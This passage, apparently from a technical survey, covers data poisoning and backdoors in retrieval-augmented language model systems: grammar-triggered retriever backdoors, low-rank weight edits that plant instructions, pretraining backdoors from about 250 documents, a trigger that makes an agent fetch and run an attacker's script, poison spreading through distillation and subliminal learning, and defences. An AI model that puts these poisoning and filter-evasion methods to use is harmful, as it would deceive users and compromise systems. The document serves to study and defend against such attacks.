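| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 32.92% | 3.94% | 60.93% |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 35.29% | 3.74% | 59.74% |
| 63 in-batch, altered ones removed, 64 hard | 72.69% | 21.95% | 57.97% |
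| 128 hard | 82.73% | 40.85% | 60.24% |

With 63 in-batch and 64 hard negatives, removing the altered passages raised the attack's success rate from 32.92% to 72.69%. This is good evidence that altered pairs in the same batch weaken the backdoor, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same change made much less difference without hard negatives. This is probably because the retriever can already reject most in-batch negatives by their subject, so learning to match errors hardly reduces the loss further.

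A developer can't simply leave out hard negatives, since doing so lowered the share of correct queries with a correct passage in the top five from about 60% to 51%. Using only hard negatives is the worst choice for security, but it also makes the attack easier to notice because planted passages then appear for many correct queries. With mixed settings, which are common in training, the attack succeeds less often but the backdoor is much better hidden.

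### How many altered pairs the attack needs

An attacker will rarely control 20% of a training set. Dinzinger and colleagues collected 198 million question-answer pairs from the web, and 20% of those would be about 40 million, far more than the owner of a few websites could supply. But 20% of a company's own set of 1,000 pairs would be only 200.

Long and colleagues also tried altering between 5% and 50% of the training pairs on WebQuestions, using a smaller corpus of 210,000 passages with 100 planted ones. Success rose with the share of altered pairs, except between 15% and 30%. Altering 15% therefore worked better than altering 5% or 10%, but an attacker who already has 15% may gain little from a few thousand more pairs. Success was highest at 50%, which the researchers consider easy to detect. They didn't test shares below 5%, so these results don't show whether five planted tickets in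 a set of 1,000 pairs (0.5%), the example in the previous section, would have any effect.

The attack's success may also depend on the number of altered pairs rather than their share of the training set. In the five-dataset table, success rises with the number of altered pairs without exception, from about 220 in CuratedTREC to about 14,000 in SQuAD, although the share was always 20%. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot settle the question. If the number does matter, a small company is at less risk than the percentages suggest, and a developer with a very large training set is at more risk.

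The attack's success also depends on the type of error. When Long and colleagues used one type at a time, wrong verb forms brought a planted passage into the top five for 20.37% of faulty queries, swapped synonyms for 20.18%, and wrong prepositions for 2.22%.

The attacker needs errors in both the query and the passage of each pair, which rules out some routes of attack. The owner of a website with an FAQ page controls both, but a customer who files a ticket writes only the passage if the company has a language model write the queries. The model will probably write a grammatical query even from a badly written ticket, in which case the pair doesn't train the retriever to match errors. The customer would have more influence if the company used the ticket's subject line as the query.

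### Backdoored retrievers offered for download

An attacker who trains and publishes a retriever controls the whole training set and can poison any share of the pairs. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who publishes a retriever and a document collection together as a ready-made way to update a language model's knowledge. Some of the triggers are rare strings, such as "cf" and "tq", which the attacker types. Others are common phrases, such as "Can you tell me?", so that users set off the backdoor unknowingly.

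For each poisoned query, a language model writes passages that support the attacker's chosen answer. These passages serve as positives in the contrastive loss for the query with the trigger attached, and random passages from the collection serve as negatives. Cheng and colleagues use a separate trigger for each kind of question, such as "who" or "where", and map all questions of one kind to a single answer, which narrows what the retriever has to learn. They also use the language model to extract subject-object relations from each query, and adding these to the positives improved retrieval for both clean and poisoned queries.

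Their experiments measured the generator's answers, unlike those of Long and colleagues. With rare strings as triggers, four language models of about 7 billion parameters gave exactly the attacker's answer to between 64% and 90% of poisoned questions across four question-answering datasets. On Natural Questions, the language model Vicuna gave the attacker's answer to 90% of questions with a rare string and 89% with a common phrase. Its accuracy on clean questions was 39.3% and 43.8% respectively, close to the 42.0% of a clean system. These experiments assume that the searched collection contains all of the attacker's passages. The attacker can easily arrange this if the victim downloads the collection as well as the retriever, but would have more work to do if a company took only the retriever and searched its own documents.

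*DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier attacks succeed less often when the system prompt tells the generator to check the retrieved text or use its own knowledge, as many system prompts do. Adding such instructions cut the average success rate of five existing attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. An attacker could plant a counter-instruction that tells the generator to rely only on the retrieved text, but a retriever without a backdoor will not return it for a customer's question about dropped wifi, because the two are unrelated. An earlier method, GASLITE, can get the counter-instruction retrieved by adding optimised words to it. However, these words raised its perplexity to about 2,800, compared with 35 for normal text, which makes it easy to filter out.

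Dai and colleagues therefore edit a finished retriever so that it returns the instruction for a chosen question. An auxiliary network, which they train on 100 examples, calculates a small change to one of the retriever's weight matrices:

ΔW = UVᵀ

If W is an m by n matrix, U is m by r and V is n by r, with r much smaller than m or n. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an r of 8, the attacker would set 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The training loss pulls the chosen question and the planted instruction together, and pushes away a similar question and a similar but harmless instruction. A second term penalises any movement of the question vectors, since moving them would disturb ordinary searches. The auxiliary network trains in under six minutes, and the edit for one question then takes about 2.5 seconds.

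The attacker still has to plant the instruction and several PoisonedRAG-style false passages in the corpus. Dai and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the generator gives the attacker's answer and leaves out the correct one. With Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o mini as the generator and a system prompt that asks for checking, their attack succeeded on 94% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 48% for the best earlier attack. Across six language models, three datasets and two versions of Contriever, the success rate ranged from 65% to 95%.

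However, they edited the retriever separately for each of the 100 questions in a dataset, whereas a single published model has to work against all victims. When one edit covered 25 questions, the success rate was 78% to 83%. The edit also became easier to notice. On HotpotQA, nDCG over the first 100 results fell by 4.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for an edit that targeted one question. The drop also varies by retriever. On Natural Questions, even a one-question edit lowered GTE's nDCG by 2.6 points.

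Dai and colleagues tried versions of Cheng and colleagues' attack under the same strict conditions, and the best one succeeded on 65% of questions. Training the retriever with this attack on Natural Questions also made it noticeably worse on the other two datasets, so anyone who compared it with a clean copy would detect the tampering. The comparison favours the newer attack, because the older one was not designed to overcome a generator that checks its sources.

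Developers have good reasons to use retrievers that strangers have modified. Dai and colleagues count over 355 fine-tuned versions of one popular embedding model, bge-m3, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A Korean version alone had more than 85,000 downloads. The safetensors file format guards against hidden code in a model file, but it cannot show whether someone has changed the weights so that the retriever returns the wrong documents. Signed models, which a later section covers, let users check who published the weights.

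Dai and colleagues cite *PoisonGPT* as a precedent. In this 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security hid an altered language model on Hugging Face. The alteration lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by less than 0.1%. The model was not a retriever, and Mithril disclosed the alteration itself. Long, Cheng and Dai and their colleagues likewise poisoned their own retrievers. They showed that the attack is possible and takes few resources, but they did not identify a retriever in real use whose training data or weights somebody had compromised. Download counts do not measure how often that happens.

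### Filters and rewritten queries

The likelihood filters that catch optimised nonsense do not catch grammar errors. Long and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to score 210,000 Wikipedia passages, 100 passages with added errors and ten nonsense passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method. The scores of the nonsense passages were distinct from the rest, but those of the passages with errors overlapped with the clean ones. Filtering by the length of each passage's vector failed for the same reason. Dai and colleagues' instruction is fluent English, and their attack still had an 89% success rate against a filter that combined perplexity, fluency and vocabulary measures.

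Rewriting the query worked much better against the grammar backdoor. Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each faulty query before the search. In the smaller WebQuestions set-up, this cut the share of queries with a planted passage in the top five from 6.59% to 0.10%. For the top 50, the share fell from 15.26% to 1.33%, slightly below the 1.43% for queries that never had errors.

They nevertheless call this defence impractical, because a developer would have to anticipate the attack and because a paraphrase can change what the user meant. The first objection is weaker than the second, since a developer who rewrites queries for another reason, such as correcting spelling, gets the protection without knowing about the backdoor. Rewriting requires an extra model call per query, and it will not remove a trigger that the new query has to keep, such as a product name. It also leaves the backdoor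 in the weights, so the protection ends if the developer stops rewriting queries.

Adding a second scoring method does not necessarily stop an attack through a compromised retriever. Dai and colleagues combined the edited retriever with BM25, giving BM25 30% of the final score, and their attack still succeeded on 90% of questions. They accept that an independently verified reranker might help. But in a small check on 50 queries, editing a reranker raised the planted instruction's average relevance score from 0.000 to 0.999, so a reranker from an unknown publisher is another model that an attacker could have altered.

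TrustRAG, a defence that clusters the retrieved documents and removes suspicious ones, at first held the attack's success rate to 22%. After Dai and colleagues adapted the planted instruction to the defence, the average success rate rose to 72%. Cheng and colleagues suggest checking a document collection for unusual clusters before using it, but report no test of this.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

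Another reply is to train the retriever to rank planted text lower. This method, adversarial fine-tuning, uses false passages as hard negatives. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, had a language model rewrite correct passages by adding invented facts, reversing key facts or inserting faulty reasoning. They then trained a small dense retriever with a margin loss:

L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

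Here s is cosine similarity, q is the query, d⁺ is the correct passage, and d⁻ is a false rewrite of d⁺ or, for clean examples, a random passage. The loss is zero when d⁺ scores at least 0.2 higher than d⁻. False rewrites made up 30% of the negatives.

The results show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm from fine-tuning. An attack counted as successful if the false passage ranked above the correct one and misled the generator. With 10% of the Natural Questions data poisoned, fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, but with 5% poisoned, it raised the rate from 6.1% to 9.1%. Each test included between 33 and 190 questions that the attacker could target, and each ran only once. If the 5% test was the one with 33 questions, the increase was from two successful attacks to three.

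Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorised which passages are correct for its training queries, and they do not claim that it works on other kinds of data. On a medical dataset, attacks succeeded about as often against it as against the ordinary retriever. Their stronger result comes from an answer-time filter, which removes each retrieved passage in turn and checks how the generator's answer changes. The filter eliminated every successful attack in the conditions they tested, but it needs six generator calls per question instead of one. They acknowledge that it cannot detect two planted passages that make the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

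Chen and Zhang (2025), in *RetrieverGuard*, fine-tuned retrievers without queries. They passed each genuine text through the retriever twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and treated the two slightly different vectors as a matching pair. The negatives were other genuine texts and a false version of the same text, written by GPT-3.5. To test the retrievers, they added a second set of false versions to four search collections. The table gives nDCG@10 for their larger retriever (1.5 billion parameters).

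| Collection | Original retriever, no false texts | Original retriever, false texts added | Fine-tuned retriever, false texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.776 | 0.694 | 0.712 |
| HotpotQA | 0.903 | 0.795 | 0.803 |
| NFCorpus | 0.390 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.443 | 0.348 | 0.395 |

Fine-tuning recovered about half of the loss on Climate-FEVER, but less than a quarter on the other three. The test was also fairly easy, since the same model wrote both sets of false texts from the same originals. Chen and Zhang name overfitting to particular types of false text as a limitation.

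Neither experiment tested a backdoor, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly exclude the kind that Long and colleagues built. There is little reason to expect the defence to work against it, because adversarial fine-tuning teaches a retriever to prefer a true passage to a false one on the same subject, whereas the grammar backdoor makes it retrieve passages on other subjects, which may be true. The results on negatives suggest that adding grammatical errors to some of the hard negatives would be a more direct defence, since the retriever could no longer lower the loss by matching errors. Long and colleagues did not try this, and a developer would first have to know, or guess, that grammar was the trigger.

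## Planted documents in the generator's training data

An attacker who plants text in the generator's training data can change what the generator writes, even if the retriever and the corpus are clean. A retriever with a backdoor controls only which passages the generator reads. The effect of the planted text depends on whether the generator receives it as input during training or learns to produce it as a target.

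### Input text and target text

Suppose the router company fine-tunes its generator on past questions. One example contains the question "wifi keeps dropping since the update", the manual passage, the fraudster's ticket with its false support number, and an answer. The whole sequence is 600 tokens long, and the answer takes up 40 of them. Since the loss normally covers only the answer, the developer masks out the rest:

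L = −Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

Here xₜ is the t-th token of the sequence, and mₜ is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for the question and passages. The 560 masked tokens, including the ticket's false number, add nothing to L.

The masked tokens still influence the weights, because the probability of each answer token depends on them. If an employee wrote the answer from the manual, training makes the manual's advice more probable when a ticket like the fraudster's is in the input. But if a language model wrote the answer and copied the false number, the number is part of the target. Suppose the generator gives the number's first digit a probability of 0.3. That token adds −log 0.3, or 1.20, to the loss, and training can reduce this by making the generator memorise the number or copy phone numbers from tickets. If several planted tickets give different numbers, only copying works for all of them.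 The generator may then repeat a number from a ticket filed long after training.

Masking does not apply when a company trains the model on the documents themselves, for instance to teach it product names. mₜ is then 1 for every token, and the model learns to reproduce the ticket. The same is true of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge text collection.

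A developer could also deliberately put false passages into the fine-tuning prompts, which RAFT does not do. The answers paired with those passages would determine whether the generator learns to resist false claims or repeat them. The table shows results deduced from the loss, not measured.

| Passages in the prompt | Target answer | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and unrelated passages | Taken from the manual | Choosing the passage that fits the question |
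| Manual and false ticket | Taken from the manual | Preferring the manual, by any feature that separates it from the ticket |
| False ticket alone | Repeats the ticket | Trusting tickets |
| False ticket alone | Correct answer from another source | Relying on memory instead of the passages |

In the second row, which looks like the best lesson, the generator may separate true passages from false ones by a feature that has nothing to do with truth. If a language model wrote all the false passages, the generator can learn to avoid that model's style, and a fraudster who writes like the manual would get past it. In the last row, a generator that learns to rely on its memory will resist the planted ticket, but it may also ignore next month's manual. A fair test would therefore need false passages from a new source and true passages that contradict the generator's memory. A later section covers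 the separate problem of training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text.

### How many documents a pretraining backdoor needs

Earlier researchers on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead tested a fixed number of planted documents. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

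The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each set and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

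Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it without first training the model to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

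The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A chart in Anthropic's account of the study shows the weakest effect in the smallest model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the others.

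Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. The trigger's rarity in clean text probably matters too, because adding more clean text then gives the model few examples that contradict the backdoor.

In a second experiment, the poisoned examples taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many fell in the same batch, possibly because the attack requires a certain number of separate weight updates.

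An attacker can combine this backdoor with corpus poisoning to target a RAG system. Anthropic points out that somebody could put the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its content. In the help desk, a ticket containing the trigger could turn the answer to a customer's question into gibberish. The ticket would be harmless to a generator without the backdoor, so a fact-check of the corpus would not flag it.

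The near-constant number applies to triggered behaviour and not to general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when part of its training data is corrupt:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

P is perplexity on clean text, ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, doubling the clean data around a fixed amount of poison would roughly halve the damage. In the experiments, a changed with the model's size and the length of training. A few hundred bad documents in a huge training set are therefore unlikely to make a generator worse overall, so a backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary tests.

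Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training set, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. A later section covers how pages get into web datasets.

### Fine-tuning and later clean training

A company like the router maker will fine-tune a model far more often than it pretrains one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with the three trigger words. For every poisoned example they included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal, so that the model learned to tell the two situations apart. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted this formula to the results:

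ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

ASR is the proportion of harmful requests containing the trigger that the model complies with, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The formula predicts that a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is only a guide within the range they tested.

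The German-switching attack also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Its success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training recipe. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

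The grammar backdoor left open whether an attack on a retriever depends on the number of altered pairs or on their share of the training data. These results show that the number matters far more for generators, but the same may not hold for retrievers, because their contrastive loss also compares each altered pair with others in the batch. Five planted tickets would probably be too few for either of the fine-tuning attacks above, but a fraudster with fifty accounts could file enough.

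Later training on clean data weakens the backdoor. In Pythia, the success rate started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. How quickly it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

Training that opposes the planted behaviour works faster. Souly and colleagues took models with the German-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and close to zero in Pythia. This was an easy test because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A company that doesn't know its assistant gives out a fraudster's number in certain cases has no reason to write examples against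 it.

Souly and colleagues do not claim that their pretraining backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial assistant. They also leave open whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviour such as harmful actions by an agent (a model that can use tools and run commands).

### A backdoor that runs commands

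Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. After the trigger, an agent that writes commands for a computer's terminal was supposed to write one that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can change that script at any time. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, training it first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for completing tasks.

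One trigger was an odd string of ten punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might well type without the attacker's help. The table shows results after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | File path: at least one success in 32 tries | File path: success per try | Odd string: at least one success in 32 tries | Odd string: success per try |
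|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is the relevant measure when an attacker needs only one success among many users, while the per-try figure is closer to the risk one user faces. These figures are averages, and individual runs differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the 32-try figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

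The wording of the poisoned documents mattered more than their resemblance to the agent's later conversations. Some documents imitated a conversation in which the agent saw the trigger and wrote the command. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose version succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data overwrites a learned response but leaves a learned fact in place. Filters that look for chat transcripts would miss the prose documents, and a company that trains on technical notes and support tickets would find them hard to recognise because they look like the rest of its collection.

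But 250 documents were not enough for this attack. The agent never wrote the command in any of the five runs that used so few. A share of 0.1%, by comparison, is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the odd string, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual tries. The same number of documents also gave different results in different models. With 50,000 documents and the odd string, the figures were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each run was done only once and the corpora differed in size, so these results cannot establish a different rule either.

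Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive later training, but most of the effect disappeared in that study's test with German questions. Hu and colleagues' own agent experiment is better evidence of survival, although its largest model is smaller than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models that Souly and colleagues used.

### When a poisoned model writes training data for another

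Many developers train new models on the answers of existing ones. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoned content passes from one model to the next this way. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data for Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters. They then had these models answer ordinary queries and measured the infection rate, which is the share of answers that contain the attacker's content.

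Ordinary attacks worked well on the teacher but barely reached its answers. Several backdoors succeeded on 95% to 100% of queries with the trigger, for example, yet the infection rate was 1.1% at most across all the ordinary attacks and below 0.5% in nearly every case. The reason is that the teacher produces the poison only when a query calls for it:

infection rate ≈ p · s

Here p is the share of queries that contain the trigger or concern the poisoned subject, and s is the teacher's success rate on those queries. Liang and colleagues searched three public query sets for subjects that an attacker might choose, such as Donald Trump. In four comparisons, the share of related queries was 0.00%, 0.09%, 0.23% and 0.24%. A perfect attack would therefore infect at most about 0.24% of the answers. Poisoning more of the teacher's data can raise s, but it doesn't change p, because the attacker does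 not choose the queries.

A help desk has less protection than this suggests, because all its queries are about one company's products. If 5% of them concern dropped wifi and the teacher gives the fraudster's number in 90% of those cases, 4.5% of the answers carry the number. Even 0.24% of 100,000 answers is 240, and Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 examples to plant their fine-tuning backdoors. The two kinds of attack are not identical, but a low infection rate does not guarantee a clean student.

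*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which poison did spread from a teacher model to its student. The teacher's training data contained 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total. In the targeted scenario, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. This fits Liang and colleagues' explanation if the queries used to train the student covered the targeted subject.

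In the Virus Infection Attack, the attacker inserts the message, called the payload, into otherwise normal answers about other things instead of adding separate poisoned examples. The fraudster, for example, would add "for any problem, call this number" to a useful answer about invoices. The teacher learns to add the message to answers in general, so ordinary queries can trigger it, whatever their subject.

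To choose where the payload goes, the attacker scores short phrases in the training answers:

S(c) = log N(c) − log maxᵣ N(c, r)

N(c) is the number of times phrase c occurs, and N(c, r) is the number of times continuation r follows it. Suppose "you may want" occurs 1,000 times and its most common continuation follows 20 times. Its score is log(1,000/20), or about 3.9. An equally frequent phrase whose most common continuation follows 900 times scores only 0.1. The first phrase is a better place for the payload because its next words are harder to predict, so the model can easily learn to insert the payload there. A language model can also write a few words around the payload to join it to the text. Liang and colleagues call these words a shell.

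With four-word phrases, the infection rate was 62% for a false fact, 86% for praise of a chosen person and 88% for a biased recommendation. Adding the payload to the end of the answer gave rates of 78% for the praise and 73% for the recommendation, but only 0.2% for the false fact. Liang and colleagues report that students trained on such answers were about as vulnerable to the attack as their teachers.

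The method often weakened the attack on the teacher. The success rate of one backdoor, which makes the model give negative replies, fell from 99.5% to 56.6%. Mixing the new examples with ordinary poisoned ones raised it to 100% and still infected 71% of the answers. Liang and colleagues do not guarantee that the attack will be as strong in the student.

A detector that looks for sudden changes in perplexity found 87% of payloads in random positions. It found only 29% when the attacker chose the positions by score and added a shell, and it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples. However, a payload that appears in most answers is easy to find by looking for repetition. A person who reads twenty answers about invoices will probably notice the same phone number in many of them, and so would a program that counts repeated phrases.

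### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that has no visible connection to the trait, so reading the answers does not help to detect it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats as well. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

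Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's trait is a small change δ to those weights. This changes its output on the number task by Jδ, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

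Δθ = η JᵀJδ, and so δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

where η is a positive step size. The inner product of the two changes cannot be negative, so the student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's change. By imitating the numbers, it also takes on part of whatever else δ contains, such as the fondness for cats. If the student starts from different weights, the same change has no clear counterpart in it.

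Most tests between different models support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that none of three animal preferences transferred between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the skill of counting letters. When the teacher and student were copies of the same Qwen model, the student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% for the untrained model. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

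A different base model greatly reduces the transfer but may not remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small models and counted a student as affected if it was more likely than every control student to choose the target animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were affected, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19% were affected, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% were affected, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

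Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which is evidence against the view that LoRA causes it. LoRA saves compute by training only a small low-rank change to the weights, similar in form to the retriever edit of Dai and colleagues. In another test, they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. The Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, and the OLMo students 5% to 36%. A filter that removes every mention of cats would leave these frequencies unchanged.

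*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few tokens carry most of the signal. These tokens occur where teachers with different traits would choose different words. Leaving them out of the loss removes most of the effect, but a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for would have trouble finding them. The paper also lists backdoors among the things that other researchers have transferred through subliminal learning. A backdoor could therefore reach a student even if no query contains its trigger, whereas ordinary poison usually fails because it needs such a query.

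The router company would meet the shared-base condition if it fine-tuned an open model on its tickets and then used that model to write training answers for a fresh copy of the original. Using a teacher from another model family would reduce the risk but would not stop a payload visible in the answers. A retriever would also share a base with its teacher if it were built from the language model that writes its training queries. However, the students in the experiments above learned to predict text, and traits may not transfer in the same way when a retriever learns to score passages.

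## Wrong labels from teacher models, and how they are corrected

Accidental labelling errors are common in widely used training sets. Correcting them improves retrieval, but usually by only one or two points of nDCG@10. The corrections also come from teacher models, which make errors themselves.

### Where honest errors come from

Most false negatives are passages that nobody judged. MS MARCO, a set of questions from the Bing search engine, has 8.8 million passages but an average of 1.1 labelled positives per question. *RocketQA* reports a manual check of the top unlabelled results for 100 of these questions, in which about 70% were relevant. A developer who takes hard negatives from the top of the results will therefore collect many passages that answer the question. The problem may well get worse as retrievers improve, because a better retriever puts more of these passages near the top.

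Cutting documents into passages creates more false negatives. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish retriever, used document titles as queries and passages from the same documents as positives. A second passage from the same document tends to rank near the top for that title, so it can be chosen as a hard negative. Skipping the first few results, a common precaution, did not reliably remove such passages. The router company would have the same problem if it split its manual page on wireless connections into three parts and labelled only the first as relevant.

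*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the relabelling study mentioned earlier, counts false negatives in six training sets. The table gives the share of pairs in which GPT-4o-mini flagged at least one hard negative as relevant, and the share in which GPT-4o confirmed one.

| Training set | Training pairs | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
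|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |

The paper's text gives a maximum of 56% for MS MARCO, as the preprint did, but the counts in the paper's table (326,301 of 485,823 pairs) come to 67%. The 67% figure is probably right, because the text also states that MS MARCO accounts for 91.6% of all affected pairs, which agrees with the table.

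The two-thirds figure is the share of MS MARCO pairs with at least one false negative, so the share of negatives that are wrong is lower. Each question has 25 hard negatives on average. Across all the training sets, 58% of affected pairs had exactly one false negative, and the average was about two. If MS MARCO follows the same pattern, roughly 6% of its hard negatives are false. The 70% in *RocketQA* is much higher because it covers only the top-ranked results.

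Synthetic queries cause a different error, the false positive. Suppose a customer submits a ticket complaining about a blinking orange light, and a model generates the query "what does a blinking orange light mean?" from it. The ticket contains the question but not the answer, yet it becomes the positive for that query. Real questions can also be unclear. Dinzinger and colleagues found "Will it be painful?" on a podiatry website, and nobody could match that question to the right answer without knowing which page it came from.

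Teacher models can also make systematic errors. A teacher might always score a tidy manual page above a badly spelled ticket, even when only the ticket contains the fix. These errors are harder to notice than random ones because the labels look consistent.

### What one false negative does to training

The contrastive loss makes a false negative much more damaging than its share of the data suggests. Suppose the retriever scores the labelled manual passage 0.80, an unlabelled ticket with the correct fix 0.82, and two irrelevant passages 0.30 and 0.20. With the temperature τ at 0.05, the slope of the loss gives the push on each score:

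∂L/∂sᵢ = pᵢ/τ for a negative, and ∂L/∂s⁺ = −(1 − p⁺)/τ for the positive

Here pᵢ is passage i's share of the total, and p⁺ is the positive passage's share. Training lowers a score when its slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

| Passage | Score | exp(s/0.05) | Share of total | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, labelled relevant | 0.80 | 8,886,111 | 40.1% | up, 11.97 |
| Ticket, relevant but labelled irrelevant | 0.82 | 13,256,519 | 59.9% | down, 11.97 |
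| Irrelevant passage | 0.30 | 403 | 0.002% | down, 0.0004 |
| Irrelevant passage | 0.20 | 55 | 0.0002% | down, 0.00005 |

The ticket receives more than 99.99% of the downward push. The two truly irrelevant passages receive almost none, because the retriever already scores them far below the positive. The ticket and the manual both match the query, so their vectors are probably close together. Pushing the ticket's score down may therefore disturb the manual's score, which training is meant to raise.

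The low temperature causes much of this concentration. If τ were 1, the ticket would receive 47% of the downward push instead of nearly all of it. Developers choose low temperatures to focus training on the retriever's closest mistakes, which helps when the hard negatives are true but does harm when a relevant document has been labelled as a negative.

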